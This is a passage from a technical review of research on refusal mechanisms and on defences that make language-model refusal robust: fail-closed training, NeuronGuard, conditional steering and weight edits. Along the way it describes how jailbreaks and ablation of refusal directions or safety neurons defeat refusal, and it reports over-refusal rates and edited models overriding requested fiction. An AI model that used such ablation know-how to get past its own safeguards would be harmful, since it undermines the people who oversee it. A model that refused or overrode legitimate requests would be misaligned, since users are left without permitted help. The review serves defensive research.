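importance = (how strongly the neuron pushes the gap) × (how much its activity changes when the prompt is disturbed)

The top 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the total, were all in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Switching them off reduced the gap by 56.6% on 200 harmful prompts that weren't used to select them. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. By this measure, the 50 neurons appear to be the refusal mechanism.

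In the full answers, however, turning the neurons off changed the form of the response for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but only three answers complied, and all three included disclaimers. The most common change, seen in 57% of responses, was from a stock apology to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. On 17 prompts about suicide, seven responses went from unclear to a definite refusal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives, not whether it refuses.

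One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. In a test on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, most refusals turned into compliance. That test covered only the first 60 tokens of each answer, which may be too few to tell a long warning from real help, but the paper doesn't establish whether this explains the result. The 520 requests are better evidence because the sample is much larger.

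The same kind of edit reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B, so other models are organised differently and may not have a 50-neuron layer of wording.

A component can correlate with refusal without controlling it. Liu and colleagues saw this even more clearly in other behaviours. Some neurons reacted strongly to whether a prompt was in English or Chinese, but the model kept answering in the right language with 200 of them switched off. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of an open model, warns that a direction can also separate harmful from harmless prompts very well by relying on superficial features of the wording. An editor therefore has to change the component and check the effect by reading whole answers, since the first word can change while the refusal remains.

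### Why several directions are not redundancy

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has very little backup, however many refusal directions a model has, because losing one is enough to end most refusals. They call such refusal "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out instead of staying shut ("fail-closed").

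Whether extra parts help depends on how they work together. Suppose refusal involves five directions, and an attack suppresses each of them with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. If refusal needs all five, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If any one of them is enough, the attack has to suppress all five, and the probability is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

With the first arrangement, adding directions makes the model easier to attack. With the second, it provides redundancy, but only if the directions fail independently. If all five depend on the same earlier computation, an attack on that computation suppresses them together, and the probability goes back to 0.2. In the ordinary chat models that Coalson and Hong examined, six quite different jailbreaks all weakened the same direction.

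The angle between two refusal directions doesn't determine whether one can serve as a backup for the other. Even directions at right angles may depend on the same earlier step, in which case disabling that step would disable both. The shared core that Joad and colleagues found is the kind of common dependence that would cause this.

Ordinary models may have some backup refusal mechanism, but it evidently isn't enough to keep them refusing. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models and found evidence of refusal features that stay dormant until other features are suppressed.

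### Training a model to refuse without its usual direction

Developers can create redundancy by training the model to refuse while part of its refusal mechanism is disabled. Two earlier methods, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, do this by removing a single refusal direction during training. DeepRefusal removes it at random layers and token positions, and also trains the model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer.

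Coalson and Hong object that these methods protect the existing mechanism without building a second one. Their own method repeats the exercise, and each time it blocks every direction found so far. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained chat model, keep a frozen copy of it, and start an empty list of refusal directions.
2. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from a difference-in-means estimate and adjusts it to make its effect on refusal as strong as possible.
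3. Add the direction to the list.
4. Build an operation that removes every direction on the list from an activation.
5. Run the model on a batch of harmful prompts, with this operation applied at every layer and token, and measure how far the model is from refusing. This is the safety loss.
6. Run the model normally on a batch of harmless prompts, and measure how far its predictions have moved from those of the frozen copy. This is the utility loss.
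7. Change the weights slightly to reduce the safety loss plus λ times the utility loss, where λ sets the balance between the two. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for all the batches.
8. Go back to step 2 with the altered model. Stop after ten rounds.

Coalson and Hong keep whichever of the ten resulting versions has the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of prompts. The blocking happens only during training. The finished model runs with all its directions available and no added component, so its refusals come from its own weights.

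Step 4 needs some care, because removing directions one at a time can undo earlier work. Take the activation (2, 5, 1) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first gives (0, 5, 1). Removing the second from that gives (−2.4, 1.8, 1), which again has a component along the first direction. Coalson and Hong avoid this by first replacing the listed directions with a set at right angles to one another that covers the same space. If Q is the matrix with those vectors as its columns, the operation on an activation h is

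h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example this gives (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either direction.

The safety loss for a harmful prompt x and a refusal y is

L_safe = − sum over tokens t of log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; directions blocked)

The loss is the ordinary one for predicting text, except that the model has to predict the refusal while the known directions are missing. The next word of the refusal adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Since the model can't use the old directions to raise the probability, training has to teach it another way to produce the refusal.

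With this loss alone, the easiest solution would be to refuse everything. The utility loss prevents that:

L_util = sum over tokens t of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token and p is the current model's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = sum over possible tokens v of p₀(v) × log(p₀(v) / p(v))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model opens its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. If training changes these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If training changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.83. The penalty therefore grows quickly as the model becomes more likely to refuse a harmless request.

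The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. The harmless set included 200 that only sound alarming, which discourages the model from refusing whenever a prompt contains a suspicious word. In most cases the original model wrote the training answers, so that the new refusals would match its usual style. When the answers came from another source, more attacks succeeded and the model refused more harmless prompts.

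### Results of fail-closed training

Coalson and Hong trained five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested them against six kinds of jailbreak. On average, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with about 28% for the original models. The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, down from about 95%.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Compliance with ordinary harmless prompts | Compliance with alarming-sounding harmless prompts |
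|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 99.3% → 97.4% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98.9% → 98.3% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 97.5% → 97.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 97.4% → 96.2% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 94% → 96% |

The 88.5% is an average of two quite different tests, weighted equally. On ordinary requests, compliance fell by about one percentage point. On harmless requests that sound alarming, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, so over-refusal rose from about 8% to 20%. This may understate over-refusal, since the training data included 200 alarming-sounding prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The test also had only 50 such prompts, so each answer is worth two percentage points.

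The rival methods complied with fewer harmless prompts, averaging between 70.5% and 77.8%. DeepRefusal, for example, had an attack success rate of 3.3% and complied with about 77% of harmless prompts. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations, came closest on safety. Its attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for fail-closed training, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The claim that fail-closed training gives about the same protection with less over-refusal is therefore better supported than the claim that it gives more protection.

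The fail-closed method didn't always have the lower attack success rate. On Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model, the rate was 0.7% with DeepRefusal and 1.9% with the fail-closed method. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

To test whether the training created redundancy, which low attack success rates alone don't show, Coalson and Hong compared their method with a variant that blocked only the newest direction in each round. In Llama3-8B, each version yielded five directions that caused a fair amount of refusal when added to harmless prompts, so the two looked similar on that test. Adding a direction shows only that it can cause refusal, so testing for redundancy requires removing directions to see whether the others still cause refusal. With all ten directions removed, the attack success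 rate was 97% for the variant and only 1% for the full method.

It is less clear what the new mechanisms are. The first five directions were active on harmful prompts, and each jailbreak weakened some of them more than others, as one would expect from redundant mechanisms. Directions six to ten were hardly active. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction can capture, in which case the method built a backup that can't be fully described with its own tools.

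The protection also fails against some attacks. One type of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma2-9B. Attacks that control the beginning of the model's answer succeeded more than 80% of the time against Llama3-8B, the model with the best results in the main test. None of the models in these tests was trained to reason at length before answering, as many newer models are, and Coalson and Hong warn that refusal may work differently in those models.

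The training needs fairly little computation and data. Each update takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, while latent adversarial training takes about eleven times as much. Most of the benefit came by the sixth or seventh round. Training on a quarter of the data worked nearly as well as using the full set, with attack success rates on Gemma2-2B of 2.2% and 1.1% respectively.

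### Spreading refusal across neurons

Someone with access to the weights can disable individual neurons as well as suppress directions. An earlier defence, SafeNeuron, identifies once which neurons are most involved in safety, then freezes them during further safety training. Because those neurons can't change, the training has to create additional ways of producing refusals in the rest of the network.

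Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, argue that a list made once goes out of date, because training changes which neurons matter. NeuronGuard makes a new list every 200 training steps. At each layer, it fits a small classifier that separates 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones, and selects the 5% of neurons to which the classifier gives the highest weights. It then trains the model with three losses:

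L = L_refuse + L_refuse, neurons off + KL(p_off ‖ p)

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts as usual, and the second trains it to refuse with the selected neurons set to zero. The third keeps the model's predictions on a harmful prompt similar whether those neurons are on or off. As other neurons take over part of the refusal, the next list includes them, and training switches them off too.

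NeuronGuard is for developers who are fine-tuning a model for some other task, such as sorting news articles, and want the model to stay safe. The weight updates that reduce the task loss and the safety loss often conflict. When they do, NeuronGuard picks one of the two updates at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other.

Gao and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, five kinds of jailbreak succeeded at most 1% of the time. An attack that disables safety neurons succeeded 2–4% of the time, compared with 81–89% for undefended models and 21–28% for SafeNeuron. When the list was made once, as in SafeNeuron, instead of being updated regularly, that attack's success rate on Llama rose from 4% to 29%. Accuracy on the task fell by only one to three percentage points, although Qwen's accuracy on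 school mathematics problems fell from 65% to 58%.

Fail-closed training uses KL divergence on harmless prompts to keep the model close to its original behaviour, whereas NeuronGuard uses it on harmful prompts to make refusals consistent. NeuronGuard has no term that directly discourages over-refusal. Gao and colleagues judge each defence by task accuracy and attack success, and neither measure would show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests. There is therefore much less evidence about NeuronGuard's effect on usefulness than about that of fail-closed training.

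NeuronGuard also chooses its neurons by how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. These neurons correlate with harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal, so some of them may have little to do with refusing. The low attack success rates suggest that the choice works well enough in practice, perhaps because the lists of neurons are long and change often.

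Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper limit on attack success. The proof assumes that an attacker can exploit each safety neuron with probability α, independently of the others. With s such neurons, the probability that the attacker can exploit at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ˢ, so leaving fewer within the attacker's reach lowers the risk. But the proof also assumes that the neurons switched off during training stay off. The finished model runs with all of them on, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

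## Steering a model towards refusal and storing the change in its weights

Fail-closed training and NeuronGuard strengthen refusal by training the model further. Steering along a refusal direction is quicker because it needs no training, but it also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. Researchers have since tried to make steering selective and to store its effect in the weights, so that the model refuses without being steered each time it runs.

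### Adding a vector while the model runs

The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Software performs this addition for every token, usually at several layers. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, warn that a high strength can make the text incoherent, while a low one may do nothing. The right value varies enormously between models. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,800 for two Gemma 3 models.

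The formula adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about. In the earlier three-number example, harmful prompts averaged 2.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones −2.6. Adding 4 units moves these averages to 6.4 and 1.4. The harmless average is now close to the old harmful average, so the model starts refusing harmless prompts. When Kasliwal and colleagues steered six chat models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, refusal of ordinary harmless prompts rose from under 1.5% to between 22% and 68%.

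### Steering only when a prompt matches a condition

Lee and colleagues' answer is conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the vector only if the prompt passes a test. It needs a behaviour vector, which pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector, which helps to detect the prompts that should trigger the push. They built a version for harmful prompts as follows:

1. They combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 openings of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). From the activations over these openings they computed the behaviour vector for each layer, using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most.
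2. They computed the condition vector in the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and an equal number of harmless ones. This time they averaged the activations over the whole prompt.
3. A search program tried different layers and thresholds, and kept the combination that best separated the two sets of prompts.
4. In use, the software checks each prompt at the chosen layer. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the answer.

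The whole operation is

h′ = h + f(s) × αv

where f(s) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The quantity s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto the condition vector c. This works out to the cosine between h and c with any minus sign dropped.

Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a function to make the check more predictable, which this example omits. If h = (2, 5, 1) and c = (0.6, 0, −0.8), then h · c = 0.4, c has length 1 and h has length √30 ≈ 5.48, so s = 0.4 / 5.48 ≈ 0.07. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the check at layer 7 triggered steering when s was below 0.048, so this prompt would not have triggered it. A low similarity can indicate harm because the search also chooses which side of the threshold counts as harmful, and that side differs between layers.

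CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on new harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on new harmless ones. Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse any prompt that contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can reverse the comparison so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This kind of restriction worked better for subjects that are distinct from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

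CAST works only as well as its condition, and later tests found conditions that worked badly. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Kasliwal and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B with CAST refused only 9.8% of the sexual-content prompts it was supposed to refuse. On crime, they found that Llama-3.2-1B with CAST refused 65.4% of harmful prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones. Plain steering produced exactly the same rates, as would be expected if the condition held for every prompt.

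*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested whether CAST could also reduce toxic language. In a small Gemma model, the condition was often not met, so the model kept its abilities but became only a little less toxic. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, CAST lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The drop was smaller in a larger Qwen model, perhaps because larger models represent the condition more clearly.

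CAST can also fail after it has correctly detected a harmful prompt. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), three kinds of jailbreak had a 100% success rate against it because the added vector made the model's output repetitive, and the automatic judge counted the repetition as compliance. The attackers did not get useful answers. A different gate, which reads the refusal direction in the outputs of a layer's components, had the lowest attack success rate of the steering methods compared. The best place to detect refusal in a model may therefore differ from the best place to steer it.

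### Why steering remains an added component

Both methods give only secondary refusal, because separate software has to add the vector each time the model runs. With CAST, the software also has to check every prompt. Anyone who copies the weights gets the original model without the extra refusals.

Steering is also awkward to run. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that fast software for serving models relies on a fixed sequence of computations, which steering interrupts. Better engineering could reduce this problem, but the operator would still have to run the extra software for every request.

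### Turning a direction into a change of weights

Plain steering adds a constant vector to a model's activations, but a weight matrix cannot hold a constant. It multiplies its input, so an input of zero always gives an output of zero. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that plain steering therefore cannot be converted into an edited matrix. Some networks have separate bias terms that could store the constant, but many current language models have none at the relevant points.

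A matrix can, however, store a change in proportion to what it already writes. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is a direction of length 1, the edit

W′ = W + a × ddᵀW

multiplies the part of W's output that lies along d by 1 + a. With a = 0.5, a component of 2 becomes 3 and a component of −2 becomes −3. Steering moves harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, whereas this edit moves them further apart. But it cannot create a refusal signal that the model lacks, because half of nothing is still nothing.

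Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, store a refusal direction in another way. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α × ŝw̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is a difference-in-means direction of length 1, computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α × (w̄ · x) units of ŝ to the output, where w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in W's original output. If W produces (3, 1, 2), the average is 2, and with α = 0.1 the edit adds 0.2 units. If the average were −2, the edit would subtract 0.2 units, which pushes the model away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend a small, consistent push towards refusal, but the formula doesn't guarantee one, so the case for ROSI depends on its test results.

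Without any training, ROSI raised or preserved a high rate of refusal in nine chat models. Yi-6B-Chat's refusals of harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and it still answered 97.7% of harmless ones, down from 99.6%. Llama-3.1-8B already refused 98.2% of harmful instructions, but its attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks fell from 14.8% to 1.8%, and its MMLU score hardly changed (68.0 and 67.6). Models that started with weaker defences often improved more, but they remained easier to attack. The same jailbreaks still succeeded 36.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, down from 90.7%. The smallest Qwen model's compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so these figures may underestimate how often the models refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

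ROSI edits every layer. Sun and colleagues instead use the steering vector to find out which parts of the model deserve an edit. Their method, Steer2Edit, looks at each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer's attention part) and each MLP neuron. It computes the cosine g between that component's average output and the steering vector. A positive g means that the component tends to push towards refusal. The size of the edit is

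λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings that limit the number and size of the edits. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets an edit of (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 1. One with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, which weakens it, and one with g = 0.1 gets nothing. Most components are in this last group, so the edit leaves them alone.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models with 7 billion parameters against two kinds of jailbreak. At equal scores on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, it improved safety by an average of 17.2% over the best form of steering, though one form of steering came close on one of the models. The edits that increased refusal were mostly in a few attention heads, which is a little surprising because Kasliwal and colleagues found refusal mainly in the outputs of the MLPs. The two studies used different models and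 different ways of measuring importance, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

The effect of a stored edit can disappear when the model is trained further. Glass and colleagues stored a direction for brevity in the weights of five models, then trained the models on general instructions. Across their experiments, this training undid an average of only 0.4% of the change to the weights, but in two of the five models most or all of the shortening disappeared because the rest of the network had changed around the edit. They did not test an edit that strengthens refusal, but their results suggest that a developer who makes one should test the model again after any further training.

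### C-ΔΘ

Kasliwal and colleagues wanted CAST's selectivity in a model that runs without extra software. Their method, C-ΔΘ, combines a search for the parts of the network that matter to refusal with a short period of training that changes only those parts. "Circuit" in the paper's title refers to these parts. The procedure for one category of harm, such as crime, is:

1. Take a harmful prompt and run the original model on it twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal ("I can't assist with that") and once by the opening of a compliant answer ("Sure! Allow me to").
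2. For each output channel of each MLP, estimate how much the prediction of the next token would change if the channel's activity in the refusing run were replaced by its activity in the compliant run. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes, give this estimate without a separate test of every channel.
3. Average the size of the effect over many prompts, rank the channels across all layers, and select the top 15% or 20%. These channels account for less than 5% of the model's weights.
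4. Make two copies of the model. Train one to begin its answers to harmful prompts with refusals, and the other to begin them with compliance. In both copies, block every change outside the selected channels.
5. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first copy's, multiply the difference by a strength α, and add the result to the original model.

In symbols, with θ₀ for the original weights, θ⁺ for the refusing copy and θ⁻ for the compliant copy, the update is

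θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Suppose one selected weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the compliant copy. The difference between the copies is 0.04, so with α = 2 the edited weight is 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.58. If both copies had moved to 0.53, the difference would be zero and the weight would stay at 0.50. The subtraction therefore cancels what both copies learned, such as the style of the training prompts, and keeps what distinguishes refusing from complying.

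To choose the strength α, Kasliwal and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while holding over-refusal within 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. The published account gives α for crime prompts on Llama-3.1-8B as both 3.0 and 0.7, which would make the experiment hard to repeat.

The subtraction comes from contrastive weight arithmetic, an earlier method by Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger that trains the two copies without first selecting a small part of the network. The compliant copy matters a great deal. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained only a refusing copy and used it directly, it refused 93–100% of harmful prompts in every category and model, but it also refused 19–99% of harmless prompts, including over 90% on Llama-3.1-8B.

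### Results on crime prompts

Kasliwal and colleagues tested each method on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per category. The results for crime on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Needs an added component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 42.2% | 1.2% | No |
| Steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | Yes |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% | Yes |
| Weight arithmetic without localisation | 86.0% | 15.4% | No |
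| C-ΔΘ | 83.6% | 2.6% | No |

C-ΔΘ refused about as many harmful prompts as steering did, with about a tenth of the over-refusal. It was not clearly better than CAST here, since the two differed by nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones, which could be chance. Its advantage in this case is that the refusals come from the model's own weights. C-ΔΘ was also more reliable on other models. For crime prompts on Gemma-3-4B, it refused 90.8% of harmful prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones, compared with 78.4% and 19.4% for CAST.

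The edited Llama model also resisted disguised requests unlike its training prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the crime edit raised the model's refusal rate from 32.0% to 83.8%.

### Does the localisation matter?

The experiment in the fourth row of the table was meant to answer this. It applies the same subtraction to the same kind of weights (MLP outputs), but edits all of them instead of the selected 15–20%. Over-refusal was 15.4%, compared with 2.6% for C-ΔΘ, and Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection.

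That conclusion is too strong, because the training also differed. The version without localisation went through its data 25 times instead of eight, and it used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and then merges them into the weights. That version also wasn't always worse. For sexual content on the same model, it refused 63.6% of harmful prompts and 3.8% of harmless ones, compared with 63.8% and 7.2% for C-ΔΘ.

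A second control uses the same training but edits the channels with the lowest scores instead of the highest. For crime on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusal of harmful prompts to 65.0%, compared with 83.6% for the selected channels. Averaged over all five categories, refusal was 20 percentage points higher with the selected channels. On Gemma-3-4B the average advantage was only about 4 points, and for health questions the lowest-scoring channels produced more refusals of both kinds. Both edits used the same strength, so the test doesn't show whether a stronger edit of the lowest-scoring channels would have matched the selected ones.

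Kasliwal and colleagues also trained contrastive weight arithmetic across all of Gemma-3-4B, including the attention parts. They rejected this version because over-refusal could jump suddenly. For health questions, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusal of harmless prompts from 4.2% to 40.2%. But for sexual content, at a strength of 1.0, it refused 83.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 74.2% for C-ΔΘ, with nearly the same over-refusal (3.6% and 3.2%). Localisation seems to make the strength easier to set and often reduces over-refusal, but the evidence that it is essential is mixed.

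### Where C-ΔΘ is weak

The method was much less effective for health and legal advice. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusal of health prompts from 12.2% to 51.4%, but the model then refused 10.8% of harmless prompts. Refusal of legal prompts rose from 4.4% to 42.6%, with 6.2% of harmless prompts refused. On Gemma-3-12B, refusal of health prompts reached only 14.2%.

Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that models do not distinguish these categories clearly from permitted ones, so there is less for the edit to strengthen. The prompts may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues made the data by rewriting harmless instructions to touch on a given category. One "harmful" health prompt is a request for three words on feeling unwell, and a legal one is a request for three terms defining a court verdict. Answering such prompts is hardly dangerous, though an operator might want a model to avoid the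 subjects.

An edit for one category also affects others. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of requests that a model might be expected to refuse, the crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on health questions from 50% to 90%, though there were only ten such questions. The search also selected many of the same channels for different categories. For any two categories, an average of 57% of the channels selected for either one were selected for both, compared with about 11% for random selections of the same size. This fits the shared core of refusal that Joad and colleagues found. C-ΔΘ separates harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones fairly well, but it doesn't give an operator separate controls for crime and health.

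Operators can merge edits for several categories into one model. Where two edits change the same part of the network, merging averages them, and where only one does, merging halves the change. On Gemma-3-4B, merging the edits for sexual content and health lowered over-refusal from about 6% to 1.6%. It also lowered refusal of sexual prompts from 88.2% to 82.2% and refusal of health prompts from 53.0% to 39.6%. The drop in over-refusal may simply result from a weaker edit, since merging halves many of the changes.

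The damage to other abilities was small in most tests. Kasliwal and colleagues used MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about things such as format. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| Crime edit | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| Hate-speech edit | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
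| Health edit | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| Legal edit | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| Sexual-content edit | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, but three of the five edits lowered IFEval scores by 5 to 8.5 points. With a drop of that size, users would probably notice the model following instructions less exactly. Gemma-3-4B's IFEval score stayed within about a point of the original, so the method does not always cause this loss.

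All these results come from a single random seed. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a run with another seed would give somewhat different figures. The size of that variation is unknown without repeated runs, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. The tests also stopped each answer after 50 tokens. Like the 60-token limit in the test by Liu and colleagues, that may be too short to show whether a model that begins with a refusal goes on to help.

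### An edit that needs no training

C-ΔΘ requires gradients and two trained copies for every category. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, describe an edit that only requires running the model on a small set of paired prompts. They used it to make models disobey instructions to lie and instructions to be sexist. Neither experiment tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for malware, and a model usually succeeds by giving an honest or fair answer rather than by refusing.

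For lying, they asked the model the same 25 general-knowledge questions under instructions to answer falsely and under instructions to answer truthfully. They recorded how active each input channel of each weight matrix was in the two conditions. If F is a channel's average activity under the bad instruction and T its average activity under the good one, its contrast is

c = vF − (1 − v)T, where v = r / (1 + r)

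The setting r determines how much more active a channel must be under the bad instruction to get a positive contrast. For lying they used r = 0.37, so v ≈ 0.27. A channel with activity of 6 against 2 gets

0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 2 = 0.16

while a channel with 5 against 2 gets

0.27 × 5 − 0.73 × 2 = −0.11

The contrast is positive only if the ratio F/T is more than 1/0.37 ≈ 2.7. The first channel meets this condition with a ratio of 3, but the second has a ratio of only 2.5. Longer prompts raise the measured activity, and the prompts that asked for lies were slightly longer, but this could raise the ratio only to about 1.26, far below 2.7.

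Each weight's score is its absolute value times the contrast of its channel. In the first channel, a weight of −0.5 scores 0.08 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.016. The method selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 + α, where α is negative. For a weight of 0.8, α = −0.5 shrinks it to 0.4, α = −1 deletes it, and α = −1.25 reverses it to −0.2. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose α for each model on a separate set of prompts and rejected values that made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

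Sometimes fewer than 4% of a matrix's weights have a positive score, and the method then fills the rest of the quota with weights that score near or below zero. These extra weights had little effect. On one benchmark, editing only the positive-scoring weights gave the same average honesty as editing the full quota, 85.0%. Editing only the near-zero ones gave 65.1%, close to the unedited models' 63.0%.

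### Instructed lying and instructed sexism

The researchers tested the lying edit on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted what the unedited model said when asked plainly, so ordinary ignorance didn't count. On two benchmarks in which the models had orders to lie, the average share of honest answers was:

| Method | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
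|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.0% | 54.5% |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Steering | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Weight edit | 84.9% | 79.4% |

The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant on three of the five models. In a separate test of four models with instructions in a new format, the edit produced 95.8% honest answers, compared with 83.4% for steering at a single layer. In conversations with several turns, however, two of the four models became slightly less honest than their unedited versions. The edit did not affect lying prompted by incentives in the situation rather than by an order.

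In four models, the edit reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as a line of fiction, by 8 to 29 percentage points. This was mostly because the models corrected the facts instead of writing what the user had asked for, a form of overreach that a count of refusals would miss.

The researchers built a separate edit to reduce sexism, using 25 questions about gender paired with instructions to answer in a sexist or a fair way. On 116 new prompts, the edit lowered the average rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Steering lowered it only to 50.9%, and a system prompt asking for fairness lowered it to 30.2%. The edit and the prompt together lowered it to 11.9%.

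The prompt and the edit seem to work largely independently. The prompt alone left about 52% of the sexist answers. If it also left 52% of those that remained after the edit, the rate with both would be 0.52 × 24.3% ≈ 13%, close to the measured 11.9%. The edit also still works if someone removes the prompt.

The sexism edit reduced MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, and made two of the models worse at following harmless instructions about style. Llama's sexism edit also made it more honest when ordered to lie, although the edit's prompts had nothing to do with lying. The edit probably also weakens a general tendency to obey instructions about how to answer, which would explain why the models got worse at following harmless ones.

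## Rerouting the internal states that lead to harmful answers

The edits in the previous section change how readily a model refuses but leave it able to write harmful answers. Zou and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from producing those answers. They called their approach "circuit breakers", after the switches that cut off a dangerous electric current. Their main version is representation rerouting.

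### Why target the answer and not the request

Zou and colleagues argue that a model has to pass through much the same internal states to write a harmful answer, however the attacker disguises the request. A defender who targets those states needs a good sample of harmful answers, which is easier to collect than a complete list of attacks.

Longer answers also give the defence more chances to interrupt the model, because an attack has to keep working until the answer is complete. Suppose a defence had a 2% chance of interrupting the model at each token, independently of the others. Over 200 tokens, it would stop the answer with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98. This estimate is optimistic because real tokens aren't independent, and a good attack may suppress the defence throughout.

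### The training procedure

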